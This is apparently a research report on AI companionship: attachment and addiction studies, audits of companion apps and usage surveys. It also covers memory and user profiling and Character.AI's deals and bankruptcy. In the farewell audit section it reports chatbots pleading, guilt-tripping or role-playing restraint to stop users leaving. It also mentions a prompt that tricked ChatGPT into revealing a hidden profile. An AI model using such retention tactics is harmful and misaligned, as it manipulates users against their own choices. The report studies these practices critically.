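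In the strict psychological sense, attachment means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, uses the relationship as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction requires something different, such as losing control over a habit or continuing it despite serious harm. Liking a chatbot or using it a lot is not enough to meet either definition.

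By that standard, Kirk and colleagues showed only part of attachment. Their question about sadness covers separation, and wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot resembles seeking comfort, but they did not test whether the chatbot gave anyone a secure base. A few points more sadness on a 100-point scale is also far milder than grief.

The records of the review's original search did not survive, so it relies on a reconstructed set of studies, which it doesn't present as complete. It also combines physical robots and scripted chatbots with modern language models, though it analyses them separately.

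Other researchers compare chatbot use to addiction. Another review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, likens the grief and anger of Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who said that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to stop. The most common pattern was escape into role-play. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that heavy chatbot use can act like a behavioural addiction in people vulnerable to psychosis.

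Accounts from distressed users are good evidence that severe cases exist, but they can't show how common they are, because people who use a chatbot without trouble have little reason to write about it. Companion companies can also profit from much weaker bonds, since a user who would be slightly sad to lose a character may renew a subscription without coming close to a clinical definition of attachment or addiction.

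## Audits of live apps and records of who uses them

The experiments so far mostly used chatbots that researchers had built or adapted, whereas audits test the apps people use. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues said goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times and recorded the replies.

### 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers studied the moment of leaving because some users announce it. They searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and found a farewell in 23% of those on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those on Flourish, a wellbeing app. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when its most engaged users are about to leave.

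In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 separate conversations like this on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to the farewell was manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. In their closing discussion, De Freitas and colleagues put the share at nearly half, which their counts don't support.

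They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The last two columns of the table come from experiments they ran afterwards.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
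| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

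Chai's low rate is surprising because Chai had published a reward model trained to keep people replying, and such a model should make a chatbot less likely to accept a goodbye gracefully. Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the audit. The researchers also tested Chai through a developer interface, which may not have behaved exactly like the app.

### What the tactics do to people

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

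All five tactics kept people longer. The strongest was hinting at something left unsaid. After this hint, people sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a polite farewell. The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. The absolute gain was about three messages and 80 seconds.

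Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry replies were short. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers measured these feelings with a questionnaire afterwards rather than varying them at random, so the explanations are less certain than the effect.

They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered the manipulative reply. A company would record these answers as engagement, but much of it was people trying to leave without being rude. In three quarters of the conversations, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite to the chatbot. When Jessie pleaded, for example, one person replied, "You have been more than enough."

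A further experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. A chatbot evidently doesn't need much rapport to influence what people do next, but ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar one is weak evidence of what a year-long relationship would add.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Neediness, pressure and physical restraint all raised the intention to quit. Premature exit made no detectable difference, and neither did the hint, the tactic that had kept people longest. These people were only imagining themselves as users, but a company that tested both conversation length and retention, as Chai did, might well drop the clingy replies and keep the hints.

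### Did anyone intend it?

The audit shows how the apps behave but not why. A company might have trained its model on whether users reply, or told its characters to discourage people from leaving. The model might also have learned the behaviour from fiction, where lovers often object to parting. On Character.AI, users write the characters, so a character may write that he grabs the user's arm because his author described him as possessive.

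De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open in their questions for future research, but elsewhere they write that some apps "actively exploit" goodbyes. They cite Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them, but it differs from the other apps in many ways, including its single wellness character, so the comparison can't establish that the commercial motive is responsible. Company documents or a test of the same model before and after engagement training would be better evidence.

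If the manipulation comes from engagement training, it should appear mainly in products from companies that train this way. If it comes from imitating fiction, any model playing a jealous boyfriend, including a frontier lab's, might do it. The audit did not include a general-purpose assistant, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

### Five companion apps, screen by screen

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined everything a new user sees, because language is only part of what keeps people in an app. They listed more than 130 companion apps, partly from searches of the Irish and UK Google Play stores in November 2025. From those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise the character, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Character.AI and Talkie aren't among the five,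 so these are the most popular apps only in a fairly narrow category.

One researcher followed a fixed script in each app, signing up, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancelling. As part of the script, the researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would do to bring the user back. Two researchers independently annotated each app's recordings for every stage except sign-up, then compared their notes.

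The audit found 276 dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by manipulating choices or information. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as hidden prices, and 100 concerned choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. The other 89 fitted neither group. Replika had the most in the first two groups, with 50. But apps with more screens have more places to find dark patterns, so the counts are a poor way to rank the apps.

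Many of the techniques are familiar from mobile games. All five apps use in-app currency, and Linky has slot machines. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more intimacy. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

Some techniques use the companion character. Replika displays the user's companion behind its subscription page and has it react happily when the user buys something for it. When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Replika's and Linky's characters asked why. HiWaifu's character made the user feel slightly guilty, then walked away, and Paradot's character sent only a portrait of itself with a blank expression. These were single messages, but they resemble those in the farewell audit.

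Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotica or objectification, while Replika had none. Linky's opening screen included characters with incest themes, and the app sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. The tester signed up as a man interested in women, but sexual content began to appear before the tester stated that interest.

The apps also worked rather badly. Rauh and colleagues recorded 65 technical faults, of which 33 were programming bugs, 25 were poor output from the AI models, and seven had an unclear cause. For example, Paradot and Nomi crashed, Nomi drew a malformed hand, and one character wrote lines as if it were the user. They did not test the models systematically, but they judged them far from the state of the art and suspected that the companies were saving money.

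This counts against the idea that companion companies have unusually capable AI. Their products seem to rely heavily on levels, rewards and notifications, which a games company could also supply. Tests of only the underlying language model would miss these features. But the walk-throughs were too short to show how a character behaves after months of use, and they describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

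### How general-purpose models compare

General-purpose models have also become more companion-like. Kirk and colleagues, who ran the trials of warm and cold chatbots, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models came from most of the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 (relationship-avoiding) to 10 (relationship-seeking). Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

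The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28. Ordinary models had therefore moved more than halfway from Llama's default to the dose of 0.5, where attachment peaked in the trials, whether or not anyone intended this.

The trend has some weaknesses as evidence. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the scores don't show how a model would behave late in a long conversation. The researchers wrote the prompts to reveal relationship-seeking, and everyday requests might produce less of it. The analysis ends in 2025, before the current models came out. It also compares models rather than products such as Replika, which add their own instructions, memory and design.

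Benchmarks could score the apps and the frontier labs' models on the same scale. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) has 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship. It scores whether a reply encourages the bond or maintains a boundary, for example by reminding the user that the chatbot isn't a person. Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that general-purpose systems often put building a relationship ahead of setting boundaries.

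An app can score high for warmth without being skilled, since a single score for empathy can reward flattery and a good companion sometimes has to disagree. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, therefore tries to separate warmth from substance. An app could look very advanced on a test with a single empathy score and mediocre on *CompanionBench*.

This evidence doesn't show whether the apps or the frontier labs are ahead. The farewell audit would be the easiest study to extend, since it needs only four exchanges and a goodbye. Researchers could have ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok play the same characters, then count the manipulative replies.

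### Where people look for companionship

In the UK, far more people turn to general-purpose assistants for companionship than to companion apps. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 33% of adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that 68% of those users named general-purpose assistants and 5% named dedicated companions. Users could name several products.

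As shares of all adults, they are

0.33 × 0.68 ≈ 22% for general-purpose assistants

0.33 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7% for dedicated companions

so about fourteen people had used an assistant in this way for every one who had used a companion product.

News reports have misstated these figures. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* presented a question about companionship and support as one about therapy. It also said that general-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten "emotional AI interactions". The survey counted people rather than interactions, and its figure was 68%.

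A second UK survey, from December 2025, had similar results. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users of language models said they used them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. Only a "small but notable minority" talked to characters on apps such as Replika and Character.AI. The 31% is a share of regular users, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 33%, which is a share of all adults.

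Companion use is much more common among young people. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, and about half of those were regular users. Companion-type products also seem to attract different people from those who use language models for emotional support. Qian and colleagues estimate that between 63% and 77% of users of companion-type products are male, while the Oxford Internet Institute found women more likely than men to use language models for emotional support.

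### How many users, and for how long

Autonomy estimated that 16 million people used English-language companion apps each day and 68 million each month, which means the average monthly user opened an app on about seven days out of thirty. ChatGPT has far more users. Rauh and colleagues cite more than 800 million a week for 2025, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion in total.

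Estimating how many of those users want company is much harder. Qian and colleagues combined usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI and put such use at between 3.4% and 39.8% of all use of general-purpose assistants. The low figure covers what Anthropic classed as companionship, role-play and emotional conversation. The high figure is based on OpenAI's categories and includes casual conversation and small talk.

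That range carries over into their estimates of web traffic. Companionship on assistants makes up 34% of all visits for AI companionship if the 3.4% figure is right, or 86% if the 39.8% figure is. Their low estimate of 805 million visits a month must be a mistake, because it doesn't fit the percentages. If 39.8% corresponds to their high estimate of 1.9 billion visits, then 3.4% corresponds to about 160 million.

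They also estimated how long people stay and how often they return, using early 2025 data from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Multiplying the two gives a rough monthly total of time spent.

| Type of product | Minutes per visit | Visits per month | Minutes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use companions, such as Character.AI | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Romantic and sexual companions | 5 | 3 | 15 |
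| General-purpose assistants, companionship only | 0.8–1.8 | 9 | 7–16 |

The row for assistants is the least reliable because traffic data can't show what people talked about. The data also mostly leave out mobile apps, where much companion use happens.

Even so, the second row counts against the theory that adult services will lead. Romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million visitors a month, more than twice as many as mixed-use companions, but those visitors rarely came back. A service that people visit three times a month has little chance to build a long relationship with them or learn much about them. Qian and colleagues suspect that the products aren't yet good enough to meet demand, in which case people may return more often as the products improve.

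Averages also hide the heaviest users, who become more visible when a service fails. The UK AI Security Institute reports that during an outage on 10 June, hourly posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum rose to more than 30 times their usual number. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Some of the surge was surely the complaining any popular service would get, and the institute gives no figures for a ChatGPT outage for comparison.

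### Why surveys and logs disagree

A survey can correctly find that a third of people use AI for companionship even if companionship makes up only a few percent of the conversations in a company's logs, because the survey counts people and the logs count conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations a month with an assistant, and 33 of those people talk about their feelings in one conversation. A survey would find that 33% of people use the assistant for emotional support, but those conversations would be only 33 of the 10,000 in the logs, or 0.33%.

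Differing definitions add to the gap. Someone who asks how to word a difficult message to their sister might call that emotional support, while the software that sorts the logs classifies it as writing help. Conversely, the software may count a novelist testing dialogue as role-play. Surveys also depend on what people remember and will admit, and a company's logs cover only its own service, so they miss anyone who runs an open model at home.

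Surveys are better for estimating how many people are exposed, and logs for estimating how intensely they use a product, so combining the two gives a rough idea of total time. If fourteen people use assistants for every one who uses a dedicated companion, and each assistant user spends 7 to 16 minutes a month on companionship, assistants would account for roughly 100 to 220 minutes of companionship for every 96 on companion apps. The figures come from different countries and years, and the 96 minutes applies only to the most engaging type of companion. But they suggest that assistants account for at least as much of this use as companion apps do, spread over many more people who each spend much less time on it.

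## Memory and user profiles in companion, dating and assistant products

Microsoft described XiaoIce's user profiles more than five years before ChatGPT could carry a fact from one conversation to the next. Long-term user modelling therefore appeared early in a companion product, though one made by a large company. It is much harder to tell which product's memory works best now, because companion companies describe theirs mainly in help pages and advertisements.

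### How a chatbot remembers an interview

A language model doesn't retain anything from a conversation after it ends. Its "memory" is separate software that saves some text and adds it to the model's input later. For example, if a user tells a companion on a Friday, "My interview is on Tuesday," the software can save that sentence and add it to the model's input in a later conversation.

The software first has to extract what is worth keeping, usually by having a language model read the conversation and write short notes. If a user mentions a job interview on Tuesday, the note might read "User has a job interview on 8 December." It should give the date because "Tuesday" will refer to a different day a week later.

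The software then stores the note. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that adds memory to other companies' products and sorts notes into types. A newer fact replaces an older one on the same subject, while events accumulate without conflicting. "User is looking for a job" is a fact, and the software should replace it if the interview goes well. The interview becomes an event once it is over.

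On Monday night the user writes, "I can't sleep," and the software has to find the notes that matter. In the standard method, which *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) uses as its baseline, software turns the message and each note into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then compares the lists using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

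Here a is the list of numbers for the message and b is the list for a note. The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. "What should I wear tomorrow?" might retrieve the note about the interview. "I can't sleep" might not, even though the interview is probably why the user is awake, because the message doesn't mention work.

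The software may also infer traits the user never mentioned. After a few similar weeks, it might add that the user gets anxious before being judged. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT note about a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

Finally, the software adds the chosen notes to the model's prompt, so the character can ask, "Is it the interview?"

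Some products skip the search and show the model a profile of the user at the start of every conversation. Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, describes a year spent working out from the outside how assistants do this. His ChatGPT profile was almost 4,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Claude's was about 1,000. The cost has two parts:

cost = (updates × cost per update) + (conversations × profile length × price per token)

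If a user starts ten conversations a day and each one loads a 4,000-token profile, the profile alone adds about 1.2 million tokens a month. Long memories are therefore expensive for a small company whose users pay a flat fee and chat constantly.

Building the software is easier. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, called ChatGPT's first memory feature "delightfully simple" because it was a tool that saved notes and included them in later conversations. Dash and colleagues got three freely available models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. The models' notes were about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's, which is far from a perfect copy but shows that a company without a frontier model can build a similar feature.

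### Visible notes, hidden profiles and training

"Memory" can mean notes that the user can read and delete, or a profile that software compiles in the background and the user may never see. Training on chats is different because it changes the model itself. If a company trained on a conversation in which a user mentioned an upcoming interview, the model might become slightly better at discussing interviews with everyone, but it probably wouldn't retain the fact that this user had one. Deleting a saved note about the interview would stop the app's character from mentioning it but would not undo the training.

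ChatGPT's memory began as notes that users could see, and OpenAI added a hidden profile in April 2025. Khemani could read his only with a prompt that tricked ChatGPT into revealing it. The profile listed a trip to Turkey that he never took. He had discussed Turkey as an alternative to Thailand, and the software had recorded both as travel history. In June 2026 OpenAI gave users a summary they could read and correct. Khemani points out that it summarizes the profile, which already summarizes the conversations, so users still can't see exactly what the model is given.

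OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete it from the memory summary, the saved notes, the original chat, and any files or connected apps that contain it. The company may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

Replika describes a similar division between memories that appear in a Memory tab and those that belong to "a deeper system" that draws on patterns in users' conversations. In that explanation, Replika doesn't say what those patterns are or how to inspect them. It also advises users to delete memories only when necessary. Separately, the character learns how to talk to users from their votes and reactions.

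Researchers can study ChatGPT's saved notes because European law entitles people to a copy of their data, and some donate it. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 notes from 80 regular users. ChatGPT had written 96% of them without an explicit request, though the researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few. 52% of the notes contained psychological information, such as beliefs, wishes and feelings. About 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said.

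Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found much the same in a larger sample of 12,112 notes from 766 people. ChatGPT had written 99.4% of them unprompted. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, but others listed exact drug doses, and one included a student's database password. More than a quarter of the users had notes that identified other people, such as a child or a colleague, who had no way of knowing about the notes.

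Both studies used language models to label the notes. Dash and colleagues found that the model's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also cover only the saved notes, not the hidden profile. European users could request their data from Replika or Nomi in the same way, which would allow a direct comparison of the notes that assistants and companion apps save.

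### Who launched what, and when

XiaoIce kept user profiles between sessions, but its working memory started empty each time. Zhou and colleagues also describe software that guessed a user's age and gender from their voice. A profile with fixed fields such as occupation can record that a user is a salesman, but it has no obvious place to record that the user has an interview on Tuesday.

The table lists the main launches since then for which there is a reasonably clear date.

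| Date | Product | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT | Limited test of saved notes, with a launch in April |
| January 2025 | Meta AI | Remembers details from one-to-one chats in the US and Canada |
| February 2025 | Gemini | Can refer to past chats, for paying users |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | Builds a profile from past chats |
| May 2025 | Character.AI | Lets all users write down key information for a character |
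| August 2025 | Claude | Searches past chats when it needs them |
| September 2025 | Claude | Adds a profile that users can read, at first on Team plans |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT | Replaces its earlier system and shows users a summary |

ChatGPT and Claude developed similar memory features in opposite order. ChatGPT first included notes in every conversation and later added search over old chats, while Claude started with search and added a profile a few weeks later. Khemani reports that Claude updated its profile daily and ChatGPT every few days. By January 2026, paying ChatGPT users could also see which old conversation an answer had come from, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal*.

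OpenAI says in *Dreaming* that its newest system revises notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". With this system, the companion in the earlier example could ask by Wednesday how the interview had gone. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, so that it could offer them the system too.

Companion apps are harder to place on this timeline. Replika's current memory covers users' tastes, pets, friends and family. According to its App Store page, the character follows up and checks in without waiting for the user to open the app. Replika may have had some of this years before ChatGPT did, but its help pages describe only the current product.

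Character.AI offered pinned and automatic memories to subscribers before giving everyone a basic version, as Wang (2025) reported in *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*. In 2026 it added a feature that automatically records characters' quirks, relationships and histories, according to Blockchain.News. This helps keep a story consistent, but it isn't quite user modelling, because a role-play app can store a lot about a character and very little about the user.

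The strongest claims about memory are the least well supported. Nerdbot (2025), in what reads like a promotional review, credits Nomi with "human-level memory" and describes its Mind Map, a display of what the character remembers. NeuronFeed, a directory of AI products, lists short-, mid- and long-term memory layers for Kindroid. Neither page gives test results, though both products may work well.

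### Who remembers best

OpenAI has tested ChatGPT's memory and published the scores. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following users' preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The score for staying current, such as noticing that a trip has ended, rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. OpenAI chose the questions, so the improvement is more informative than the final scores.

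Outside researchers often test memory with LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about histories of more than 50 chat sessions. According to *MemCog* (2026), a model that received the whole history answered 60.2% correctly. Memory systems that any developer can add to a product did better, with 67.8% for Mem0, 71.2% for Zep and 85.7% for Mastra. These scores also depend on the model that writes the answers. Still, a small companion company can get good memory by using one of these systems instead of building its own.

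Mem0 was weak at recalling what the assistant itself had said earlier, which the overall scores don't show. It scored 46.4% on these questions, compared with 94.6% for a model with the whole history, apparently because it had discarded much of the assistant's side of the conversation. This matters for companion apps, where a character might remember that the user has a sister but forget having mentioned her own.

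Changes in a user's life are another difficulty. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a benchmark that penalises systems for using outdated memories. Another benchmark, HorizonBench, tested models on preferences that had changed, and all 25 models disproportionately favoured the old preference.

These tests use invented conversations and direct questions, but companion users seldom ask a character to recall something. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Ten people agreed to release a total of 27,218 messages from their exchanges with an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. The researchers rewrote the messages to hide people's identities.

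In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, 40 (3.4%) needed something from outside the current thread. At that rate, someone who sends 60 messages a day would send about two that need long-term memory. When a message depended on something earlier, that was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A system that looked only at recent messages found what it needed 95.9% of the time overall, but only 2.2% of the time when the relevant message was far back.

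A companion that forgot every interview would therefore still get an excellent average score. Such moments are rare, which may also help explain why access to earlier conversations did not detectably increase a chatbot's appeal in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The models Behnam and colleagues tested were poor at judging when the past mattered. When the researchers labelled past messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", the models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it. A better archive could make this worse by giving the models more to bring up. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a mild case. Willison asked ChatGPT to put a pelican costume on a photo of his dog, and it added a sign for Half Moon Bay because he had mentioned being there before.

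Systems also inferred too much about people. When Behnam and colleagues asked three systems to reconstruct each person's character from the full record, all three found many of the traits the person had revealed but also added others. Each scored 0.71 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented traits. A companion that tells an anxious user "you always doubt yourself" may be wrong even if it sounds perceptive.

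The study covers only ten people, and two of them supplied 73% of the messages. Language models also produced the labels, which people then checked. The study is still a much better guide to companion use than invented dialogues are.

None of these results includes a score for Replika, Nomi or Kindroid, so they don't show whether companion apps or assistants remember people better. The published evidence shows that OpenAI has improved rapidly and that anyone can buy good memory software. It gives no sign that companion companies have a method the others lack.

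### Dating apps and paid adult chat

Dating apps build profiles mainly to predict whom a user will like. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, told investors in 2025 that a new AI recommendation system at Hinge had increased matches and exchanges of contact details by 15%. The company's figure doesn't show whether the extra matches led to better dates. Tinder began testing a feature called Chemistry in New Zealand and Australia that year. It asks users questions and, with their permission, analyses the photos on their phones for clues to their interests and personality.

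Dating apps have also started to help users write messages. Hinge introduced Convo Starters in December 2025 to suggest topics for an opening message, and Grindr has tested an AI "wingman". These tools are less intimate than a companion character, but they could produce unusually good training data. A dating app can record whether a suggestion led to a reply from a stranger who had not chosen to talk to a chatbot, which is a more direct test of charm than whether a Replika user keeps chatting. The companies have said little publicly about whether they train on this data.

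On adult subscription sites such as OnlyFans, fans pay to exchange messages with a performer, but agency staff often write the performer's side. Subscribers sued over this practice in the United States in 2024. Several companies now sell software that drafts the messages or sends them automatically in the performer's name.

Such software can use long-term memory to make messages seem more personal, for example by mentioning a fan's birthday or last purchase. The seller can see within minutes whether the fan paid for a photo or video. No frontier lab gets such a direct measure of whether flirtation leads to spending. Vendors advertise large increases in sales, but these claims don't come from controlled trials. The fan may also believe that a particular person is writing, so any success would depend partly on deception and would not transfer fully to an app whose users know they are talking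 to software.

### Advertisers had profiles first

Advertising and social media companies were modelling users long before companion, dating or assistant products could hold a conversation. Dash and colleagues describe how websites tracked people's behaviour to infer their interests and demographics, then used the profiles to target adverts and recommend content. XiaoIce started modelling users later than these companies, and Replika has built profiles for less time than Facebook and of far fewer people.

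Chatbots collect a different kind of information than websites do. A website might infer from a few searches that someone wants a new job, but that person may tell a companion chatbot that they hate their manager, are terrified about Tuesday and have told nobody at home.

A company can have information about a user and still use it badly. About a decade ago, according to Axios, Facebook automatically made a man a cheerful video of his year that included pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. Behnam and colleagues found the same basic problem in chatbots, which can retrieve details of a user's past without assessing whether the user would welcome them.

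Meta can now combine what people tell its AI with its records of their behaviour. It announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see, though not at first in the European Union, the UK or South Korea. It said it would not use discussions of topics such as health, religion or politics to target adverts. Users may tell a small companion company equally private things, but the company has no fifteen-year record of what they have liked, watched and bought.

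Garimella points out that ChatGPT's saved notes contain much of what goes into an advertising profile, such as whether someone is managing debt or trying to get pregnant. Personal information added less than half a point to political persuasion in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. But advertisers can profit from it without making their arguments more convincing, because they can use it to predict what someone may want to buy and when, such as a suit before a job interview.

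## How models, data and staff have moved between companion apps and mainstream products

A company that wants a more likeable chatbot can hire people who have built one, license their model or buy their users' conversations. Such deals should bring some of the companion apps' social skill to the frontier labs if the apps are ahead, but if the labs are ahead, the apps should be using the labs' models.

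Court filings and company statements can usually prove that a deal took place, but it is harder to show that the deal transferred social skill. An engineer who leaves a companion app for Google might work only on making Gemini cheaper to run, and a company that buys millions of chats might never train on them. The best proof would be a document that identifies the model or data, together with a measured change in how the new owner's product interacts with people. No known transfer from a companion app to a frontier lab is supported by both.

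### From Google to Character.AI and back

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both came from Google. Shazeer joined in 2000 and led the researchers who built LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. De Freitas worked at Google for about five years. Some of the knowledge behind the best-known companion app therefore came from a frontier lab.

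In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's two founders, hired some of their researchers and paid for a licence to the company's language models, while most of the staff stayed, The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using the technology. A report reposted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models* adds that investors were to receive about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the share value in 2023, when investors valued the company at $1 billion. That implies a value of about $2.5 billion if the number of shares had not changed much.

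The employees who moved were to work on Gemini. This is the strongest case of a companion company's people and models reaching a frontier lab, but Google would have had good reason to want Shazeer even if he had never built a chatbot character. He and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

Nobody has published a test of Gemini's social skill before and after the deal. Even if Gemini had become warmer, the change would be hard to attribute to the deal, because Kirk and colleagues found that models from many developers, taken together, became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

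A lawsuit over Character.AI, filed in Texas in December 2024, names Google and its parent company, Alphabet, as defendants alongside the start-up and its founders.

### Character.AI on other companies' models

Slashdot reported that after the deal, Character.AI planned to replace its own models with open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. By 2025 it was using feedback from its community to adapt other developers' models, and it said engagement had risen. One of the largest companion companies had therefore stopped training models from scratch within three years of its founding, and depended on larger developers for the most expensive part of its product.

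This fits the hypothesis that general ability comes from large developers and spreads to the apps. But Character.AI changed both its starting model and the training on top of it, so we can't tell from its report of higher engagement which change helped. The company may have given up the most expensive part of the work, building the starting model, and kept the training that matters most for rapport.

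If Character.AI's current models are mostly adapted from models that anyone can download, their value to a later buyer lies in the adaptation and in the conversations used to make it.

### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable bid.

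Character.ai had already been looking for a buyer for more than a year. A bank it hired in August 2025 approached about 28 possible buyers and investors, but only one made a proposal, and it did not lead to a deal. The company's later banker told the court that those approached had found the product and its users impressive but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

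Disney was more interested in the staff. It hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer, and he started ten days before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*, reports that Disney then set out to recruit 66 of the company's about 86 employees and planned to spend about $180 million over three years to pay and keep them. An equal split would give each of them about $900,000 a year.

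Disney also offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. It had paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy began. The court let Disney be the "stalking horse", the opening bidder whose offer others must beat.

Disney owns hundreds of famous characters, so it has an obvious use for people who know how to make a character talk. But it doesn't train frontier models, and it is not yet clear what its new staff will build.

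### The auction

The licence did not cover the app itself. On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware a day earlier, as the opening bidder for the app and nearly everything else it owned, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities.

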